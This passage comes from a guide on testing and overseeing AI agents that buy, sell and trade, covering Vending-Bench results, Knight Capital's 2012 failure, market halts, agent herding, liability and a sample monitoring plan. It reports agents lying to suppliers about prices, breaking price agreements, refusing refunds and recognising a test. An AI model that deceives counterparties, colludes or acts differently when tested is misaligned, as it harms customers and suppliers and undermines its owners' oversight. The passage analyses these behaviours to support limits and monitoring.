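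Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, and it behaved in the opposite way to Claudius. 新智元 reports that it recognised the test and recalled details of the paper describing it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that customer complaints were an exam question, and it doubted that its trading partners were real. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and paid 40 per cent more than necessary. Andon Labs thought the model's reluctance to take risks explained only part of the poor result, and the model also had trouble with memory. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the suppliers were simulated and some did cheat, but the same suspicions would misjudge real suppliers.

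Other models profited from their counterparts' trust. Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 for a can of soda but told a second supplier that the price was $1.00. The second supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the figure up. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers too. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes an earlier Claude model that also invented a cheaper competing quote.

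A model can score well without lying. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it earned more than any of the three models that did. But greater honesty doesn't guarantee a good score. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 was more honest than the earlier Claude models but made less money.

In a competitive version of the test, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. In one game the models were all buying drinks for $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody should sell below $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5's sales of water fell to nothing overnight. Opus 5 had trusted a promise that its rival had a clear incentive to break. But Opus 5 itself broke 11 such agreements across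 all the games, compared with two for GPT and one for the Chinese model Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

Opus 5 also paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six games, whereas Claudius had given stock away. The models, instructions and customers all differed, so it is unclear which caused the change. Models in Vending-Bench are told that only their final balance counts, which may encourage them to refuse honest refund claims as well as false ones. Owners therefore can't assume that an agent will be too generous just because earlier ones were.

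A good simulated score is also weak evidence that an agent can attract real customers. The simulated customers in Vending-Bench respond to things like price, season and weather, and the model doesn't have to persuade anyone that the shop is worth visiting. Andon Labs has more recently let models invent and run businesses with real money. The 15 businesses listed in *Make Me a Million-Bench* had together made 12 sales and lost about $2,700, and none had made a profit. New businesses often lose money at first, so these results may improve.

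### Running the trial

The trial should use real money, because people bargain differently when they can keep what they win. Real money also gives the model fewer signs that its customers are fake. The amounts should be small enough to lose entirely, and a budget of $1,000 with no deal above $50 would be enough for many retail agents. At this size, staff can also read most of the conversations, as Andon Labs did when it had only a few machines (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025).

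The agent's owner should recruit ordinary customers and, separately, people whose job is to exploit the agent. The testers should keep whatever they win by persuasion, false claims or clever contracts, as long as they break no law. The owner should record the two groups' results separately, using losses to testers to estimate how bad things could get and losses to ordinary customers to estimate what to expect. Anthropic's staff lost interest before they ran out of tricks, so the owner should replace the testers every few weeks.

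A person should run the same business alongside the agent, with the same stock, budget and information. Researchers should randomly assign customers and testers to one or the other. Human shopkeepers also give discounts and fall for lies, so the comparison shows which losses are due to the agent. Project Deal compared two models but didn't compare agents with people, so it can't show whether employees would have done better by haggling for themselves.

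Before the trial, each participant should privately record the lowest price they would accept or the highest they would pay. The owner can then work out what each side gained from every deal, as in the bicycle example. The owner should subtract the cost of running the agent from its gain. A simulated year of Vending-Bench cost $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. If the agent makes more than the human shopkeeper only because its customers gain less, the owner should find out whether it lied to them or refused fair refunds.

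To measure trust, the owner can arrange for some customers to make true claims and others false ones, such as reporting a missing delivery. With invented results for 100 of each, the comparison might be:

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent like Claudius | 98 | 90 |
| Agent that suspects everyone | 15 | 5 |
| Human shopkeeper | 90 | 30 |

The agent in the first row accepts almost any claim, and the one in the second treats most of its honest customers unfairly. A count of refunds alone would not show either problem clearly. The owner should also record every request for a discount, including those the agent refused. Otherwise, if customers get bored and stop asking for discounts, the owner could wrongly conclude that the agent has become firmer.

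When something goes wrong, the owner can replay the conversation several times with one change each time:

| If the failure disappears when the agent gets | The likely cause is |
|---|---|
| The item's cost or the market price | Missing information |
| A record of its earlier decisions | Poor memory |
| A firm rule, such as a minimum profit on each sale | Weak instructions or too much wish to please |
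| Proof that the customer's claim was false | Too much trust |

If none of these helps, the agent probably lacks the skill, and the owner should try a better model. If the agent buys, the owner should also send the best offer last and see whether the agent still chooses it. If it buys expert services, the owner should include a supplier that charges a low price but has a hidden incentive to do the wrong work.

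The trial has to be large enough to detect losses that users can't see. Project Deal used 782 deals across its four markets to estimate price differences of about $2.50, so a pilot with 50 deals would probably miss differences that small. If the company can't run hundreds of deals, it can have different agents negotiate over the same items, as Anthropic did, which removes much of the variation between items. The trial should also last at least two or three months, because Claudius went back to giving discounts within days of promising to stop, and customers need time to learn which claims the agent will accept.

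## Setting limits, monitoring the agent and deciding who is responsible

Each check described so far looks for a particular mistake, so an owner who runs them all will still miss something. A cap on total losses stops the system whatever the cause, whether it has misjudged its customers or has a software fault, a poor goal or false information. Knight Capital, the best-known case of missing limits, did not involve misjudging people.

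### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the program received 212 small orders from retail investors. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the program traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes while processing them. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

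The fault was years old. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the program's functions but left the code in place. That function relied on a counter to stop it sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test the old function again. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that used the same switch as the old function, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On that server the switch started the old function, which kept sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

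Knight had some warning. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, but staff didn't usually read such messages. After the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account and could not quickly tell where it came from. They had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it traded. One attempt removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which then began making the same error.

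Knight's unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit. They grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the limit could have stopped the program almost immediately, but nobody had connected it to the software that sent the orders. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when volume was high.

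Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). It had missed an earlier chance to fix the problem in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one trading desk used test data in the live market. Knight changed that desk's system but did not check which of its other systems could send bad orders.

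### Choosing the limits

Some limits would have helped Knight much more than others. A cap on the size of each order would have been useless, because Knight's average trade was only about 100 shares.

| Safeguard | Likely effect at Knight | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the price of each order | Small, except in shares whose prices moved furthest | The system misses good deals when prices change quickly |
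| Cap on the size of each order | None | Large orders take longer |
| Comparison of orders sent with orders received | A stop within seconds | Programming work and a slight delay to each order |
| Cap on total position or loss | A stop within seconds, if connected to the order system | The system may stop on a busy day for no good reason, or leave a trade half finished |
| Automatic pause after unusual activity | A stop while staff looked for the fault | Customers wait, sometimes because of a false alarm |
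| A person with authority to disconnect the system | A stop within minutes | Someone has to be on duty whenever the system runs |

A simple calculation shows whether a person can react quickly enough. If an alarm sounds when losses reach L, the system loses money at a rate of v, and stopping it takes a time d, then

total loss = L + v · d

Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute the program ran. If an alarm had gone off at $1 million in losses and a person had taken five minutes to stop the program, Knight would have lost about $52 million. An automatic stop that took one second would have kept the loss to about $1.2 million. These figures are rough because Knight's losses did not build up evenly and some came from selling the unwanted shares afterwards. For a shop agent that can lose at most $20 an hour, a manager who checks it twice a day is probably enough.

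Limits should be set outside the system they control, for example in the bank account an agent pays from, so that neither a fault in the agent nor a persuasive customer can switch them off. A second AI agent is a poor substitute for a fixed limit, as Anthropic found when the AI manager of its shop approved most requests for lenient treatment.

### Pausing a whole market

Exchanges can impose limits on every trader at once. The five-second pause in E-Mini trading seemed to help in 2010, and American exchanges have since adopted two broader systems for shares.

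Price bands prevent trades at prices too far from a share's average over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the limit is 5 per cent above or below that average for large companies and 10 per cent for most others. If a share is stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. Bands like these would have blocked most of the trades at extreme prices in May 2010.

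The second system halts the whole stock market. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13 per cent, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. Exchanges have had market-wide halts since 1988, but the thresholds were higher in 2010, and that year's crash did not reach them.

A halt gives potential buyers the time they lacked in 1987 to find out what is happening and raise money. Critics reply that traders may rush to sell as a halt approaches, a pattern called the magnet effect. Suppose the market is down 6 per cent and a fund must sell today. By waiting, it expects to get 1 per cent more if there is no halt, but 4 per cent less when trading resumes if there is one. Selling at once is better if the chance of a halt is above 20 per cent, and each fund that sells raises that chance for the others.

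China's experience in January 2016 fits this argument. Its new system paused trading when the market fell 5 per cent and closed the market when the fall reached 7 per cent. In the system's first week, the market hit the first limit on two days, and both times it hit the second within minutes of reopening. Regulators then suspended the system. The limits were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell after the first pause had little time to do it. But prices were already falling, so nobody can be sure how much the limits added to the fall.

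American evidence on trading halts is more favourable. The S&P 500 fell far enough to halt trading on four days in March 2020. On three of those days it closed below the level that had triggered the halt, but it never fell the 13 per cent that would have triggered a second one. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market and found no significant magnet effect. But the group included the exchanges that ran the system, and four halts are a small sample.

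Pausing trading in a single share can disrupt trading elsewhere. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they can't do so safely if trading in either might stop. When the pound fell in 2016, a pause in currency futures had a similar effect on automated dealers.

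Pauses seem useful when buyers exist but need time, and risky when traders elsewhere depend on the paused price. Any pause also prevents people who urgently need to trade from doing so. The owner of a trading agent should include pauses in its simulated market and check whether the agent sells faster as a pause approaches.

### Many agents selling at once

A trading halt at 7 per cent is not triggered by smaller falls that agents cause by selling together. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised this problem in June in *Agents of change*. Agents that respond in the same way to the same news could make a fall worse, especially if their goals have drifted from the ones their owners set. Breeden asked whether markets need something like a kill switch that could limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The Bank is using simulated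 markets, built with other central banks, to study which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has also become more worried. In October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Simulations described earlier produced versions of all three problems.

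These are still mostly warnings about the future. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a survey of financial firms that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, published in October. The survey found that 46 per cent of the firms used agents that could act within set limits, but only 2 per cent had given agents broad autonomy. In November the Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of agents in the most important financial functions remained limited.

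Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tested ways to stop agents selling together. In the simulation, published in October, each client has an agent that chooses investments, checks risk every day and trades immediately. Half the agents try to keep the size of price swings, or volatility, below a target. The share of its normal holdings that such an agent keeps is

the smaller of 1 and (target volatility / measured volatility)

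If measured volatility rises to twice the target, the agent sells half of the client's shares. All the agents measure volatility the same way, so many sell on the same day. Some also halve a client's holdings after a 15 per cent loss.

When agents managed 5 per cent of the market, their trades lowered prices by at least 1.4 per cent in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods. That was up to 1.9 times as much as when an automated adviser with the same views checked each client only once a month. Kohli then tried several remedies:

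| Change | Effect on the worst falls caused by agents |
|---|---|
| Varied risk limits, sales spread over several days and a breaker on the agents' share of trading, all together | 63 per cent smaller |
| More companies supplying the underlying AI models | Almost none |
| Random variation added to the agents' views | Larger falls |

Using different AI models did not help because differences in their views mostly move money from one share to another, while the risk rules make an agent sell everything at once, whichever model it uses. Varying the risk limits helped most with the volatility rule, and slower selling helped most with the rule about losses. Kohli's simplified theory had predicted the opposite, so remedies should be tested before anyone relies on them.

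Having several suppliers did reduce the effect of false information that reached only the agents using one supplier's model. Prices fell by 1.05 per cent when that supplier served 80 per cent of agents, but by 0.19 per cent when it was one of ten equal suppliers.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10 per cent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 fall by about 8.6 percentage points. They did not deepen the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, because they sold early and bought again before prices reached the bottom. A package of remedies reduced the extra fall in 2020 to about 2.5 points, but the margin of error was 2.6 points either way.

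In the simulation, the three remedies combined caused clients no measurable loss. In practice, though, a client whose agent sells over several days may get a worse price than one whose agent sells immediately. Each company therefore has a reason to leave slow selling to its competitors, so a regulator may have to require all of them to do it.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) also suggests that slower selling does not always prevent a crash. In all but one set-up, 400 language-model agents that read the same headline crashed a simulated market in every run. When the agents split their sales into smaller parts, it took more of them to cause a crash, but a larger group still caused one. Mixing three models did not prevent crashes either, since 200 agents of mixed types crashed the market in 92 per cent of runs. A crash also took more agents in a market five times as deep, but 1,500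 of them caused one every time.

Both simulations depend on invented markets, and real agents would not all act at the same moment. But both show that buying models from different companies is not enough to stop agents from selling together.

### Are existing rules enough?

Knight's case supports the view that existing rules are enough, because its failures broke a rule already in force and a special rule for AI would have added nothing. Hall made a similar argument in a 2024 speech quoted in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, saying that "the buck stops with the manager". A manager who chooses a complex trading program over a simpler one is, in Hall's view, responsible for any trouble the difference causes. Hall also said such programs need internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch.

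The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, already require much of this. They cover any program, including an AI agent, that decides the details of an order with little or no human involvement. A trading firm must test its programs, cap the price, value and volume of orders before sending them, and be able to cancel all its waiting orders immediately. Its monitoring system must produce alerts within five seconds of a problem, whereas Knight's produced none in 45 minutes. Firms have to pay for software, testing and trained staff to comply, which is harder for small firms. The rules don't cover a shop's pricing agent or a bot that buys groceries.

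One argument for new rules is that no single firm can see some of the problems. In Kohli's simulation, every agent follows a sensible rule for its own client, but together they cause harm. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* acknowledged this in April 2025, saying that controls at each firm help but that weaknesses shared by widely used models could still affect the whole system. Breeden went further in June 2026, saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that people could not realistically approve everything agents do.

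Breeden's speech raised the possibility of market-wide limits on agents but did not propose a specific rule. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, describes it as a possible change of approach after years of the Bank of England insisting that existing rules were sufficient. A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. The Bank denied this in April, saying it was already testing how herding by agents could worsen a sell-off (Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026)).

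The two sides are mostly discussing different failures. Existing rules can deal with a firm that loses control of its own agent, as long as regulators enforce them. They are less effective when many well-behaved agents sell at the same time, and they leave open who pays when a consumer's agent buys the wrong thing. New rules would also have drawbacks. For example, requiring every agent to use the same approved safety limit could make them all sell at once.

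### Who is responsible for what an agent does

A company can't avoid responsibility by blaming its chatbot, according to a Canadian ruling from February 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website said customers could not apply after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

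The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It said a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. Because it was a small-claims tribunal, its decision does not bind other courts. The case was also about careless misinformation, so the tribunal did not decide whether a chatbot can make a contract for its owner. A company should still expect to pay for what its agent promises. If an agent can agree to sell something for $1, the owner should block that offer before the customer sees it rather than hope to cancel the sale later.

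Responsibility is harder to assign when many companies use the same software. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it private information about their rents and leases, and that the software used this information to help them keep rents high. Under a settlement that the Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would:

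- stop using competitors' private data when recommending a rent
- train its models only on private data at least 12 months old
- remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or brought competitors' rents into line
- accept a monitor appointed by the court

The proposal included no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. The Department also sued several landlords, even though they had not written the software. In a separate case brought by tenants, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay over $141 million in total. Using only a company's own data and public prices reduces this legal risk, but may make the recommendations less accurate.

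Some American states have gone further. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 bans landlords from using software that combines several landlords' data to recommend rents. Another New York law requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software for all kinds of goods if two or more businesses use it and it draws on competitors' data. Businesses may not use such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressure others to adopt its recommended prices.

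American law against price-fixing generally requires an agreement, and the simulated sellers that reached the monopoly price by ignoring each other had none. A company that wrote its own pricing program would probably be outside California's new law as well. If two shops give the same language model each other's prices and follow its advice, a court might have to decide whether the shops are using common software. State laws on pricing software are new and other states are considering their own, so a company should have a lawyer check the current rules before launch and at least once a year afterwards.

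Among the unsettled questions about payments by agents, Breeden mentions how customers should authorise a series of purchases and who should bear the loss from a mistaken or fraudulent one. Until lawmakers answer these questions, the parties have to settle them in their contracts. An owner should agree with the supplier on who pays if the model fails, and keep a record of who authorised each transaction, what the agent was allowed to do and which version was running. It should also name one manager who is responsible for the agent, since a committee may hesitate while the agent loses money. The records cost money to store and protect, and a supplier that accepts more of the risk will charge more.

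### A monitoring plan for one agent

Suppose a company uses a language-model agent to buy used laptops from the public. All the figures here are invented. The agent makes 100 offers each working day and expects people to accept 40. It pays an average of $250 for a laptop that it expects to resell for $300 after repairs, and it can't pay more than $400 for any one machine. The company monitors three signals:

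| Signal | Normal | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money paid out today | $10,000 | $15,000 | The bank account refuses further payments, and the duty manager gets a call |
| Offers accepted, out of the day's 100 | 40 | 55 | The agent stops making offers until a person has read 20 of the day's conversations |
| Average resale price of the last 200 laptops, compared with the agent's estimates | Equal | 3 per cent below | The agent lowers its offers by the shortfall and makes half as many until 200 more laptops have sold |

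The payment limit works immediately, even if nobody knows what went wrong. It would stop a software fault that paid every seller twice, as well as a customer who had found a way to make the agent overpay. The company can lose at most $15,000 a day, even if every laptop turns out to be worthless. Payments would rarely reach that level by chance, so the limit would rarely block ordinary purchases. But if a school wanted to sell 100 good laptops at once, the company would have to approve the purchase separately or lose it.

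The acceptance rate is a faster warning than resale prices, as the house-buying case showed. If each person accepts independently with a probability of 0.4, the number who accept out of 100 has a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 4.9

The threshold of 55 is about three standard deviations above normal, so chance alone would trigger it on fewer than one day in 500. If a false alarm stopped the agent for a day, the company would miss 40 purchases with an expected profit of $50 each, or $2,000 before repair costs. Raising the threshold to 60 would reduce false alarms, but the company would then miss some days on which the agent was overpaying.

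Resale prices take longer to arrive but can reveal adverse selection when the acceptance rate looks normal. If single laptops typically sell for 15 per cent more or less than the estimate, the average of 200 varies by only about 1 per cent, so a shortfall of 3 per cent is unlikely to be chance. The company sells about 200 laptops a week, two weeks after buying them. If the agent's estimates became 4 per cent too high, it would buy about 600 laptops at a loss of $12 each, or about $7,200 in total, before the company had a full set of 200 resale prices to compare. Halving the number of offers after a false alarm costs about $1,000 a day in expected profit.

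The company should honour offers that people accepted before a pause, unless it suspects fraud. Refusing to pay would save some money but could lead to complaints and a case like Air Canada's. Only the manager named as responsible, or a deputy, should be able to restart the agent or change a threshold, and neither should do so until someone has written down what triggered the pause.

Once a month, the manager should stop the agent without warning during working hours and time how long offers and payments continue. The drill interrupts purchases for perhaps half an hour. If a payment still goes through ten minutes after the stop, the company has found a fault like Knight's while it is still cheap to fix.
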